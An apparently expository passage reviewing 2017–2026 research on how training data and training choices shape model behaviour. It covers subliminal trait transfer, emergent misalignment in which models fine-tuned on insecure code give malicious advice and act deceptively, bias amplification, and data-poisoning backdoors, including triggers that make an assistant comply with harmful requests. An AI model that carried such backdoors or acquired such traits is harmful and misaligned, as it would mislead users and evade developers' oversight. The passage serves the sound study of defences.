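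A little calculus takes away some of the mystery. Suppose teacher and student start with the same parameters, and a small change *d* gives the teacher its love of cats. Let *J* describe how a model's output on number lists responds to small changes in its parameters. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *Jd*. If the student takes one step of gradient descent to reduce the squared difference, with learning rate η, its parameters move by ηJᵀJd. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own change is

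dᵀ(ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

The overlap can't be negative, so imitating the teacher on numbers never moves the student away from the teacher's change in parameters, and usually moves it closer.

Suppose a model has two parameters, the first of which also controls how much it likes cats, and its output on numbers is their sum. Raising the first parameter by 0.1 makes a cat-loving teacher, whose output on numbers is also 0.1 higher. A student with a learning rate of 0.5 corrects the difference by raising both parameters by 0.05, so its liking for cats rises half as much as the teacher's did. A second student trains on the same data, but its output on numbers is the second parameter minus the first. To correct the same difference, it lowers the first parameter by 0.05 and so likes cats less.

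This argument does not apply when teacher and student start from different parameters, and Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between such models. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that transfer requires a shared starting point.

That now looks too strong. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of tests with small base models that differed in their starting parameters, the order of their pretraining data, or both. They counted a test as a success when a student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than did any of the comparison students, which had trained on numbers from a teacher without a favourite.

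| Teacher and student | Share of successes | Median rise among successes (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row has far more successes than chance would produce. A shared starting point therefore isn't necessary, but for number lists it makes the effect much larger. The second row is the most relevant to whether data is sufficient, because the teacher and student started from the same parameters and pretrained on the same documents, yet shuffling the documents removed most of the effect.

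The advantage of a shared model mostly disappeared when Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of on its finished lists. With this training, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. The student can learn much more from these probabilities than from the lists alone. Much of the transfer seems to have come from the probabilities for animal names, which the teacher supplied even when no animal appeared in the text.

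### The same numbers under different settings

Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning depends heavily on a setting called rank. Many researchers fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small addition to them. Instead of training a full 4,000-by-4,000 table of adjustments (16 million numbers), LoRA trains two thin tables whose product has that size. At rank 8, the thin tables are 4,000 by 8 and 8 by 4,000, so they contain 64,000 numbers in total.

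The original model mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers. Students trained with a teacher that loved wolves did so in 1% of answers at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256. The best rank was 8 for cats and 64 for eagles. Nief and colleagues averaged over six sets of numbers, so these results aren't due to chance in a single dataset.

The instructions at the top of the conversation also mattered. The researchers had trained the rank-32 students with a line there saying that they were Qwen, a model made by Alibaba Cloud. When the researchers removed that line for the test, the rate fell from 50% to 13%. A stance has to hold across different wordings, so a preference that weakens this much without one line of instructions does not qualify.

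Nief and colleagues conclude that the whole effect is an artefact of LoRA, because it vanished when they trained all the parameters. That conclusion is probably too general, since Tang and colleagues found the effect when training all the parameters of a much smaller model. Either way, the effect of the numbers depends heavily on settings that most people would consider technical details.

Researchers also disagree about which part of the data carries the preference. Earlier work traced it to a few "divergence tokens", places where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random draws that matched only how often each number came first in its lists. These random lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect in three small Pythia models, but 5% to 36% in OLMo models. The answer may differ from model to model.

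A preference for wolves is much narrower than a worldview. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that tests with animal-loving teachers can't show whether the student has picked up the preference or only the concept. A student fixated on the concept of owls would name them whether or not it liked them. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that when a teacher had a favourite colour, its students sometimes moved further towards a related colour than towards that favourite.

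More complicated traits can also pass through unrelated data. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student model's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27% to 60% after training on such data.

### Text from one model, scores from another

Harmful behaviour can also spread this way. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, made teachers that gave harmful answers in one narrow area, such as medical tutoring. They used these teachers to train students on ordinary requests, after filtering out harmful answers. In tests with Llama 3.1 8B, students that imitated the teachers' filtered answers gave harmful replies 58% of the time, compared with 7% for the original model and 83% for the teachers.

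They also had one model write the answers and another, the teacher, supply the probabilities for each next token that the student had to match. The table shows the average rate of harmful replies from students based on Qwen3-14B.

| | Answers written by a model that was harmful in medical tutoring | Answers written by a model that was harmful in sports summaries |
|---|---|---|
| **Probabilities from the medical tutoring model** | 52.8% | 51.7% |
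| **Probabilities from the sports summaries model** | 12.8% | 16.4% |

Changing who supplied the probabilities shifted the result by 35 to 40 points, while changing who wrote the text shifted it by one to four. A developer who inspected only the text would therefore have missed the main cause of the difference.

The two sets of answers responded to the same prompts, so this result doesn't show that text is unimportant in general. When Askin and colleagues used mathematics problems instead of ordinary requests, the rate for Llama students trained on the teacher's probabilities fell from 72% to 32%, even though there were six times as many problems. They conclude that the teacher determines where misbehaviour appears and the text controls how much of it passes to the student. The teacher's probabilities can also be counted as data, but they never appear in the corpus.

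A model can also pick up a trait from the scores a judge gives it during training. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge model with a hidden preference ranked a student model's attempts at an unrelated task, and the student sometimes acquired the preference. The results were inconsistent across 48 combinations of student, judge, task and trait. The transfer stopped when the researchers removed the difference in rewards between judges, so the trait must have passed through the scores.

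### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Emergent misalignment is a different kind of mismatch between data and effect, in which the bad content is easy to see but the model's behaviour changes far outside the subject of the examples. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning models to answer coding requests with insecure code that nobody had asked for. As *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts, the models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to code. Models trained on secure code did not do this.

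The most informative comparison in the insecure-code experiments kept the code and changed the request. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared when the user said the code was for a security course. Fine-tuning of this kind usually counts only the answers towards the loss, so both groups of models learned to produce the same code. The request changed what the code implied about its author, because someone who supplies a flawed example for teaching is being helpful. The persona selection model would predict this result.

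To test how far the effect spreads, Askin and colleagues combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising) and fine-tuned a model on harmful answers in each of the 12 combinations. The harm spread more readily to other subjects than to other tasks. A model trained on bad medical tutoring, for example, would typically be more harmful as a finance tutor than as a critic of medical writing. Open-ended prompts also produced more harmful replies, probably because a task such as summarising a mathematics passage leaves little room for dangerous advice.

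Most of these datasets consist of text that other models wrote, so some of the effect may be subliminal. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) tested this with answers that people had written on a chemistry forum. Training on the most downvoted answers made a model broadly misaligned, so the effect doesn't require text from other models. Training on the most upvoted answers to the same questions also made a model misaligned, though to a lesser extent. Good chemistry answers don't teach malice, so part of the effect may be that any narrow fine-tuning weakens the good behaviour a model learned in earlier post-training.

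*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that misalignment scores change substantially with the judge model or cut-off used to grade the same answers, so comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons between studies. The usual score also doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. The cause of the broad effect is still disputed.

### Changing the training on bad examples

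Two studies kept the bad examples and changed the training, with opposite results. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, using several schedules for raising and lowering the learning rate. They looked for a run that learned the financial advice equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no substantial example. Once they had asked enough test questions, runs with a similar loss on the training examples had similar levels of misalignment. This is some of the better evidence that data determines behaviour, at least among the schedules a developer might ordinarily try.

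*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a more drastic change to training. The researchers found that fine-tuning on four unrelated kinds of bad examples used the same small set of directions in the original model's internal activity. Ordinary fine-tuning produced misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. When the researchers removed those directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning, the rate was 0.0%. When they removed them from the parameter updates instead, it was 26.6%.

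They also added the directions to the original model without any fine-tuning, and its rate of misaligned answers rose to as much as 45.4%. The bad examples therefore seem to have strengthened a pattern already in the model. A training procedure that blocked this pattern made the same examples almost harmless outside their own subject.

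## When a model is more biased than its data

The experiments on emergent misalignment found that a change in training can make the same examples much less harmful. A change in training can also cause bias amplification, where a model is more skewed than its data. Amplification would not happen if models simply reproduced their data, so measuring it is one way to find out how much later choices contribute.

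### What to compare with what

In *BRIDGE the Gap*, a study of automated exam marking, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) define amplification as a subtraction:

amplification = Δ_model − Δ_data

Each Δ is a gap between two groups. Suppose human markers give the top score to 25% of fluent English speakers and 5% of English learners, and a program trained on those marks gives it to 26% and 4%. The gap has grown from 20 points to 22, so amplification is 2 points. Zero amplification means the model reproduced the gap in its data, and a negative value means it shrank the gap.

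The baseline has to be the training data. Critics of image generators often use employment statistics instead, which answers a different question. If 40% of a country's lawyers are women, but women make up only 20% of the lawyers in both the training pictures and the generated ones, the generator misrepresents the profession without amplifying anything. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, show that any view about the ideal share cancels out:

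(P_model − P_ideal) − (P_data − P_ideal) = P_model − P_data

People who disagree about how many women a generator ought to show can therefore still agree on whether it amplified its data.

### One model at several temperatures

Suppose women make up 66% of the people cooking in some dataset, and a model has learned this figure exactly. Asked whether an unseen cook is a man or a woman, it has nothing else to go on. By the usual temperature formula, the share of "woman" answers at a temperature of 0.5 is

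0.66² / (0.66² + 0.34²) ≈ 79%

| Temperature | "Woman" answers | Gap between women and men (points) | Amplification (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58% | 16 | −16 |
| 1 | 66% | 32 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 79% | 58 | 26 |
| Likeliest answer only | 100% | 100 | 68 |

With the same data and parameters, the sampler can therefore halve the gap or triple it.

### Early studies of image labelling

The 66% figure comes from *Men Also Like Shopping*, an influential early study in which Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a system to identify the activity in a photograph and who was doing it. Women were 66% of the people cooking in the training pictures and 84% in the system's labels for new pictures. Men were 40% of the people serving in the training pictures and 12% in the labels.

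Fewer than half of the 212 activities showed amplification, but the average increase in bias was 5.0 percentage points. The average was 3.6 points for a second system, which labelled objects in MSCOCO images. MSCOCO was also used to train the model that Norman was compared with.

Both systems chose the most likely set of labels, so they would have labelled every cook a woman if the pictures had contained no clues to gender. Most pictures did contain clues. If the system recognised the cook's gender correctly in some pictures and answered "woman" in all the others, it would have to be guessing in about 53% of all pictures to raise the share of women from 66% to 84%. The real system did not divide pictures so neatly, but the calculation suggests why better evidence in the input should reduce this kind of amplification.

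Zhao and colleagues then reduced the skew without retraining. They added a rule meant to keep the gender ratio for each activity, across the whole test set, within five points of the ratio in the training data. This cut average amplification by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. At least that part of the skew depended on how the systems chose their answers.

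*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) found flaws in the 2017 measure. It ignores how common each group is overall. If men are 80% of the people in a dataset but only 60% of the cooks, cooking is associated with women, but the old measure treats it as a male activity because most of the cooks are men. The measure also doesn't distinguish between predicting that a person is a woman because the image shows a kitchen and predicting that a person is cooking because she is a woman. The paper's replacement measure scores these errors separately.

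Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) used this newer measure in controlled experiments for *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*. They sorted small pictures of objects into two classes and inverted the colours of some, as in a photographic negative. In one version, they inverted 20% of the pictures in one class and 80% in the other. A network could then guess a picture's class fairly well just from whether its colours were inverted.

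Networks trained on the same pictures amplified this link to different degrees, depending on their design. Very small networks amplified it most and medium-sized ones least, with larger ones in between. Hall and colleagues suspect that a small network can learn only the easiest clue, while a large one can use the colours as well as the object to become more confident. The training setting that minimised amplification also differed from the one that gave the best accuracy.

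Amplification was strongest early in training and then declined, though it rose slightly whenever the researchers lowered the learning rate. They also swapped the task, so that the networks had to classify whether a picture was a negative, with the object as the misleading clue. In this version, the networks weakened the link early in training instead of amplifying it. Amplification seems to occur mainly when group membership is easier to recognise than the correct answer.

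Hall and colleagues used small classifiers and an artificial clue, so the exact figures are of little use for judging current chatbots. But they trained at least 20 networks for each setting, so their results are solid evidence for Hooker's argument that design choices affect what a model learns from uneven data.

### Why majority traits come first

Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, offer a theory of the early amplification. They split the training loss into a large part from the majority's examples and a small part from the minority's. In their simplest example, the model has a single parameter *x*:

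L(x) = x²/2 + δ(x − c)²/2

The majority's examples fit best at *x* = 0 and the minority's at *x* = *c*. The minority has a small weight, δ. When δ is 0.01, the total loss is lowest at about 0.0099*c*. Bachoc and colleagues call this solution "representative". They call the solution at 0 "stereotypical" because it ignores the minority.

Suppose training starts at −2*c* and each step is 0.01 times the slope. Gradient descent takes about 525 steps to reach 0, then about 450 more to cover 99% of the tiny remaining distance. Those 450 steps reduce the total loss by about 1%, so a developer who watches the loss could easily stop training before taking them.

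The one-parameter model can only fit a compromise between the groups, but a large network can often fit both if it trains for long enough. Bachoc and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, each representative solution in a larger model has a stereotypical one nearby, and that the two get closer as the minority's influence shrinks. In an image classifier with a 3% minority, the two solutions differed by only 0.6% of the overall size of the parameters, but getting from one to the other took 469 passes through the data.

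They also measured the delay in ordinary training. In one experiment, they cut one of ten image classes from 5,000 examples to 50. The smallest network, with 543,000 parameters, needed 450% more training to reach 90% accuracy on the rare class than to reach 90% overall. If reaching 90% overall took 20 passes through the data, the rare class would take 110. The extra training fell to 145% for a network with 42 million parameters. The delay also depended on the accuracy threshold, and at 99% it was only 62% for the smaller network and 34% for the larger one.

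This theory implies that amplification is often temporary, which gives developers a reason to train for longer. It is less clear whether the theory applies to opinions in text, because Bachoc and colleagues tested only classifiers. It could plausibly matter for rare views, since language models see most documents only a few times.

In a more practical case, Wang and colleagues trained a language model to mark short answers from a California science test, using roughly 1,400 human-marked answers for each of five questions. Top-scoring answers by English learners made up less than 1% of all answers, and answers this rare add very little to the average loss. The model widened the gap in top marks between English learners and other students by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, or 3.4% to 9.0% of the gap already in the human marks.

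They then added 20 synthetic answers per question, which combined the content of fluent speakers' best answers with the style of English learners. Amplification fell from 1.0 point to −0.1 on one question and from 1.4 points to 0.5 on another, but rose slightly on a third. Changing the data can therefore reduce a skew that training added, so a successful fix doesn't show that the data alone caused the problem.

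### Captions and prompts

Bias amplification is harder to measure in image generators, because a user's prompt may be unlike any caption in the training data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied Stable Diffusion, an open image generator trained on pictures from the web. For 62 occupations, they generated pictures from prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer" and compared their gender balance with that of training pictures whose captions named the occupation.

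The generated pictures were on average 12.57 points further from an even gender split than the training pictures. But the training captions were worded differently from the researchers' prompts. About 60% of the captions mentioned the person's gender, often when it was unusual for the job. For example, captions mentioned gender for 68% of the pictures of female mechanics, compared with 30% for male mechanics.

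Their example of engineers shows the effect of this habit. Women were 25% of the engineers in the training pictures but 10% of those in the generated pictures. This looks like strong amplification, but the generator had matched the relevant part of its data. The prompt did not mention gender, and women were also 10% of the engineers in training pictures whose captions did not mention it, compared with 40% where the captions did.

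Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with training captions that were more like the prompts:

| Captions used for comparison | Apparent amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Any caption naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Similar wording and no gender words | 4.35 |

Using the training captions themselves as prompts reduced amplification to 0.68 points. This figure somewhat understates amplification, because many of those captions specified a gender. For captions without gender words, amplification was 2.05 points.

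Most of the apparent amplification therefore came from comparing unlike things. The pictures are still just as skewed for someone who types "engineer" and gets nine men out of ten. The cause is a habit among caption writers, which is part of the data, but counting the women in the training pictures would not reveal it. Part of the remaining skew may come from the component that processes the prompts, which another company trained on data it has not released.

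### Deeper networks

Studying generators that take no prompt avoids the problem with captions. In *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias*, Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues (2025) trained several on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which 58.3% of the faces are women's. These were diffusion models, which gradually turn random noise into a picture. The researchers varied the number of encoding blocks, the stages that compress a picture into a more abstract summary.

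A network with two blocks produced women 59.7% of the time, close to the share in the data. The figure rose to 62.8% with four blocks and 71.2% with six. A larger two-block network produced women 59.2% of the time, so adding parameters without depth made little difference. In a similar experiment with handwritten digits, Hakemi and colleagues gave a two-block network almost as many parameters as the six-block one and again found little amplification.

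They argue that deeper networks merge similar training examples, and that each merged example tends to resemble the majority. A majority vote has a similar effect. Suppose 70% of the items in a dataset are blue, and a program replaces random groups of three with whichever colour is more common in the group. The blue share rises to 78% after one round and 88% after two. If the dataset had been half blue, the share would have stayed at half.

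The 13-point rise with six blocks is too large to be chance in a sample of 10,000 pictures. But the paper reports only one number for each depth, so it's hard to tell how much the result would vary between training runs.

Zhang and colleagues found much smaller changes with the same celebrity photographs. For clear-cut attributes, such as eyeglasses or being male, the shares in the generated pictures and the data differed by an average of 0.71 points. Training with three random seeds gave similar results. Their larger diffusion model also stayed closer to the data than a small one. These findings may not contradict Hakemi and colleagues, because Zhang and colleagues varied the width of the network but not its depth. Still, they are good evidence that image generators don't have to amplify the biases in their data.

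Attributes that are a matter of degree, such as looking young or smiling, shifted more, by an average of 3.25 points. Some of this probably comes from the classifier that labelled the pictures. If it labels a face "young" above a cut-off score, and many faces score close to that cut-off, a slight change in the generator's style will change many labels. This affects attributes like wearing glasses less, because few faces are borderline cases.

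### Changing the skew without retraining

Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026), in *How I Met Your Bias*, kept trained diffusion models fixed and changed only the sampler, the procedure that turns noise into a picture. One of its settings is guidance, which makes a picture fit its prompt more closely. At each step, the model makes one prediction with the prompt and one without, and the sampler exaggerates the difference by an amount *w*. In an idealised version, the share of a group *g* among pictures for prompt *y* becomes proportional to

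P(g | y)^(1+w) / P(g)^w

Suppose women are 66% of the cooks in the training pictures and half of the people overall. When *w* is 1, guidance raises their share of generated cooks to 79%, the same as a temperature of 0.5 did. If women were also 66% of the people overall, guidance would leave their share of generated cooks at 66%, because they would be no more common among cooks than among people in general. Real samplers follow this formula only roughly.

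Roos and colleagues tested guidance on digits whose background colour usually matched the digit, and on faces where most of the young people were women and most of the old people were men. Increasing the guidance strengthened these links, eventually making them stronger than in the training data, though with weak guidance and few steps they could be weaker.

The number of steps also affected the skew. Roos and colleagues asked a version of Stable Diffusion for "A portrait photo of a lawyer". As they increased the number of steps, the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, so women went from about one lawyer in 20 to one in 77. Picture quality stopped improving well before the skew stopped growing, so using fewer steps could reduce the skew with little loss of quality. They did not estimate the share of men among comparable training pictures, so the results don't show whether the model amplified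 the skew in its data at either setting.

They suggest that taking few steps introduces numerical errors, which push some pictures towards rarer outcomes. On this view, pictures made with many small steps come closest to what the model has learned. Treating those pictures as the standard is a reasonable convention, but users only see pictures made with the settings the developer chose.

### When raters reward something else

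Preference training can amplify a trait that nobody asked for if the trait tends to appear in better answers. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) showed this in *Alignment Tampering* with a deliberately silly bias toward using the word "AI". They trained a language model so that, for certain prompts, it gave either a good answer containing the word or a poor answer without it. GPT-4.1 then ranked the model's answers for helpfulness and harmlessness.

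In 41.2% of the resulting pairs, the preferred answer contained the word and the rejected one did not. The reverse happened in only 0.12%. GPT-4.1 did not favour the word itself, since it usually preferred the version without it when two answers were otherwise similar. But the preference labels recorded only which answer won, so the reward model trained on them favoured the word, and reinforcement learning raised its frequency from 19.4% of answers to nearly 100%.

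This model had learned the link between quality and the word before preference training began, so Hahm and colleagues also used the same biased preferences to train two models without the link. The share of answers containing the word rose from 10.0% before preference training to 21.4% after it in Qwen3-4B, and from 11.0% to 15.0% in Llama-3.2-3B.

Choosing among finished answers can have a similar effect. In another version of the experiment, the model used the word in 45.4% of its answers. When a reward model picked the better of two answers, the figure rose to 65.0%, and with sixteen answers, it rose to 97.2%. If answers containing the word always won, picking from two would give 70%, so the observed effect was close to the maximum. When Hahm and colleagues made answers with and without the word about equally good, the word did not become more common.

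The researchers built the link on purpose, so their study doesn't establish how often this happens in commercial models. The same thing could happen with opinions. They cite earlier work in which reward models trained to prefer truthful answers also showed political bias.

### Dividing a skew between data and later choices

A developer could trace where a skew comes from by measuring it at several points. The figures below are invented:

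| Where the developer measures | Share of women |
|---|---|
| All documents about an occupation | 58% |
| Documents worded like the user's prompt | 66% |
| The model's answers at temperature 1 | 70% |
| The model's answers at temperature 0.5 | 84% |

The data accounts for the first 66%, including eight points that appear only when the developer looks at the right documents. Training adds four points, and sampling adds 14. This division is approximate because the stages interact. If training had reproduced the 66% perfectly, the same temperature would have given 79%, so correcting the four-point error in training would lower the final figure by more than five points.

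For most of the mechanisms in these studies, the data determines the direction of the skew, and later choices change its size. Hall and colleagues found no amplification when the two classes had equal shares of inverted pictures, and lowering the sampling temperature does not skew an even split. Developers can therefore often reduce a skew by training longer or changing the sampling settings, but they usually need to change the data or add an explicit correction to remove it.

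Preference training is an exception because it can amplify a minority pattern. It raised the share of one model's answers containing the word "AI" from a fifth to nearly all, whereas lowering the temperature would have made the word rarer. A chatbot's political lean could therefore come from a majority view in its corpus or from a minority view that happened to appear in the answers raters liked.

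## Data poisoning: how little text changes a model

Sometimes somebody plants a minority pattern in a corpus. Tay's users poisoned its data by chatting with the bot. To poison a large language model's data, an attacker could publish text on the web and hope that a crawler collects it.

Poisoning experiments are useful even to people who aren't worried about attackers, because the researchers know exactly what text they added and how much. They can also test the effect of very small amounts, which wasn't done in the Norman experiment.

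Some of these experiments plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd string of characters. In others, researchers try to shift a model's stance on a subject for everyone who asks about it, without a trigger. Only this general shift resembles a change of worldview, but the best-known number in the field, 250 documents, comes from a study of backdoors.

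### The 250 documents

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models normally train on more text, so at the standard ratio of text to parameters, the largest model learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus.

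The attack aimed to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally without it. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The team repeated each run with three random seeds.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the smallest model's corpus at the standard ratio and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If success had depended on the share of poisoned text, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents to match the smallest.

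Two more experiments had similar results. In one, an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, the team fine-tuned an assistant to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples mattered much more than the amount of clean data, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

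None of these models acquired an opinion. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors from pretraining would survive post-training, and they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the switch to German. In their pretraining experiments, 250 documents compromised only a model's answers to prompts containing the trigger. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an investigation of propaganda in training data, cites the study more broadly, as evidence that 250 documents can compromise a large model's answers.

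### What outlasted post-training in 2024

In an earlier study, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then turned the models into assistants through supervised fine-tuning and preference training on clean data.

| Implanted effect | Needs a trigger | Measurable after post-training |
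|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Yes |
| Revealing the text of a private prompt | Yes | Yes |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No |
| Preferring a product or a false fact | No | Yes |

The gibberish persisted even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. To test an effect that needed no trigger, the team planted answers to 50 product comparisons, such as HP versus Epson printers, and 50 factual comparisons. After post-training, one model answered that Texas was slightly smaller than California. On held-out questions, the poisoned models were consistently biased towards the planted answers.

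These results are strong evidence that a preference can outlast post-training, but the experiments used a lot of poisoned text. In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, 0.1% would be almost 6 billion tokens. The models had also trained on only about 5% of the full corpus for their model family, so they had less other data to learn from.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a harmful action tied to a trigger survived clean post-training and appeared more often in larger models.

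### Planted comments about rival brands

In both pretraining studies, the researchers put the poisoned text directly into the corpus. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, asked how much text an outsider could get into a corpus by posting comments on other people's web pages. They multiplied three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment is extracted) × P(page passes the filters)

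The team examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They inserted their own comments into saved copies of these pages, not the live sites. The software that extracts plain text from web pages kept 71.9% of the comments. Olmo 3's filters for layout, language and quality then passed 5.5% of the pages that remained. Multiplied together, these rates give about 0.13% of crawled pages, roughly twice the share of documents that Wikipedia contributes to Olmo 3's corpus.

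This estimate is closer to a maximum than to a forecast. It assumes that an attacker comments on every page with a comment section, and that no login requirement or moderator blocks the comments. It also counts pages rather than text, and most of the text on a poisoned page would still be ordinary. If planted comments took up 5% of each poisoned page, they would make up only about 0.0065% of all the text.

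Graf and colleagues then measured how such text affects a model. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text, plus a small amount of planted text favouring one of two rivals: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, or Pfizer and Moderna. They tested each pair with 20 new statements that gave reasons such as safety or comfort. For each one, they checked whether the model assigned it a higher probability than the same statement with the names swapped. Unpoisoned base models favoured the attacker's brand 52% to 55% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added to that rate.

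| Parameters | Base model, 0.001% planted | Base model, 0.01% | Base model, 0.1% | After post-training, 0.001% | After post-training, 0.01% | After post-training, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
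| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

The base models' preference for the attacker's brand rose by up to about 20 points, to nearly three times out of four. Post-training on ordinary conversations removed most of this shift. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept 40% of its shift, while the two largest kept 4% and 14%. At the lower doses, the largest model kept about a fifth, but with so few test statements, a remaining shift of two or three points is hard to distinguish from zero.

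When the planted text was plain prose, like most real comments, rather than laid out as a conversation, the largest model's shift disappeared after post-training.

The results are harder to reconcile with the 2024 study, in which preferences persisted in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The two teams used different post-training data, which may explain the difference. It is encouraging that larger models kept less of the effect, but the largest model tested is tiny by current standards, and its post-training was only supervised fine-tuning.

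### Why a trigger is easier to teach than a belief

A rare trigger has no competition. If a string of characters never appears in ordinary text, the attacker's documents are the only evidence of what follows it. For a model that matches the frequencies in its corpus, the probability of the planted continuation is

P(planted) = n_planted / (n_planted + n_other)

where both counts cover only text about what follows that particular context. With 250 planted documents and no others, the probability is 100%, and adding another trillion tokens about other things doesn't change it.

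Now suppose an attacker wants a model to output that California is larger than Texas, and the training corpus contains 10,000 pages with the correct answer. The same 250 documents give the false claim a probability of 2.4%. In a corpus ten times as large, with 100,000 correct pages, the probability falls to 0.25%. To reach 50%, the attacker would have to publish as many pages on the question as everyone else combined.

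Post-training widens the difference. Ordinary conversations include requests for advice and comparisons, so training on them can teach the model to answer more evenly. This training is unlikely to change the model's response to the trigger much, because the trigger doesn't appear in those conversations.

In *Layer of Truth* (2025), Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka tested how false statements compete with true ones in training data. They continued training Qwen2.5 models on text that consisted entirely of true and false versions of 52 facts. The models preferred the false answer 5% to 9% of the time when 10% of the statements were false, 27% to 33% when half were false, and more than 55% when at least 90% were false. Many of the other answers were unclear, so at an even split the models probably preferred the true answer only slightly more often than the false one. That advantage presumably came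 from their original pretraining.

A coordinated campaign also has an advantage over ordinary mistakes because it repeats the same false answer everywhere. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) points out that if half of the answers in a corpus are correct and the rest are spread over many errors, the correct answer easily outnumbers any single error. With five equally common errors, each makes up only 10% of the answers.

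The brand experiment complicates the contrast between triggers and beliefs. Graf and colleagues used about 40 training tokens per parameter, so the number of planted tokens each model received can be calculated from its size and dose. The 65-million-parameter model at the 0.01% dose received about 260,000 and shifted by 9.5 points. The 709-million-parameter model at the 0.001% dose received about 284,000 and shifted by 11.1 points, although its corpus was 11 times as large. For base models, the number of planted tokens seems to have mattered more than their share of the corpus, much as it did for backdoors.

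This may be partly because the web contains few direct comparisons of Citroën and Renault, so the planted statements had little to compete with. Larger models may also learn more from each example. The difference between a backdoor and a belief seems to be a matter of degree. It should be much harder to shift a model's position on abortion or taxation, which people argue about constantly, than its preference between two car makers.

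Even with little competition, the preference was weaker than a backdoor. At the lowest dose, the largest model was trained on about 520,000 planted tokens, more than Souly and colleagues used to make a 13-billion-parameter model write gibberish on cue. Yet the largest model's preference shifted by only 11 points, and the shift was just 2 points after post-training.

Poisoned text can also simply make a model worse at predicting ordinary text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that this damage follows a power law in the poisoned share, ε:

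damage ≈ C · ε^a

The constants depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. By design, the experiments used larger shares of poisoned text than the backdoor studies. An attacker who wants to damage a model in general therefore faces a different problem from one who wants it to misbehave only after a trigger.

### False medicine and a story about arson

Training data may also contain little text that counters a false claim about a narrow medical topic. Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* by planting false medical information in a popular training dataset. According to a later review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a 0.001% dose of misinformation increased harmful completions by 4.8%. The attack used no trigger, so it could affect any patient who asked about the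 topic.

The poisoned models scored as well as before on standard language benchmarks, so a good score isn't evidence of clean data.

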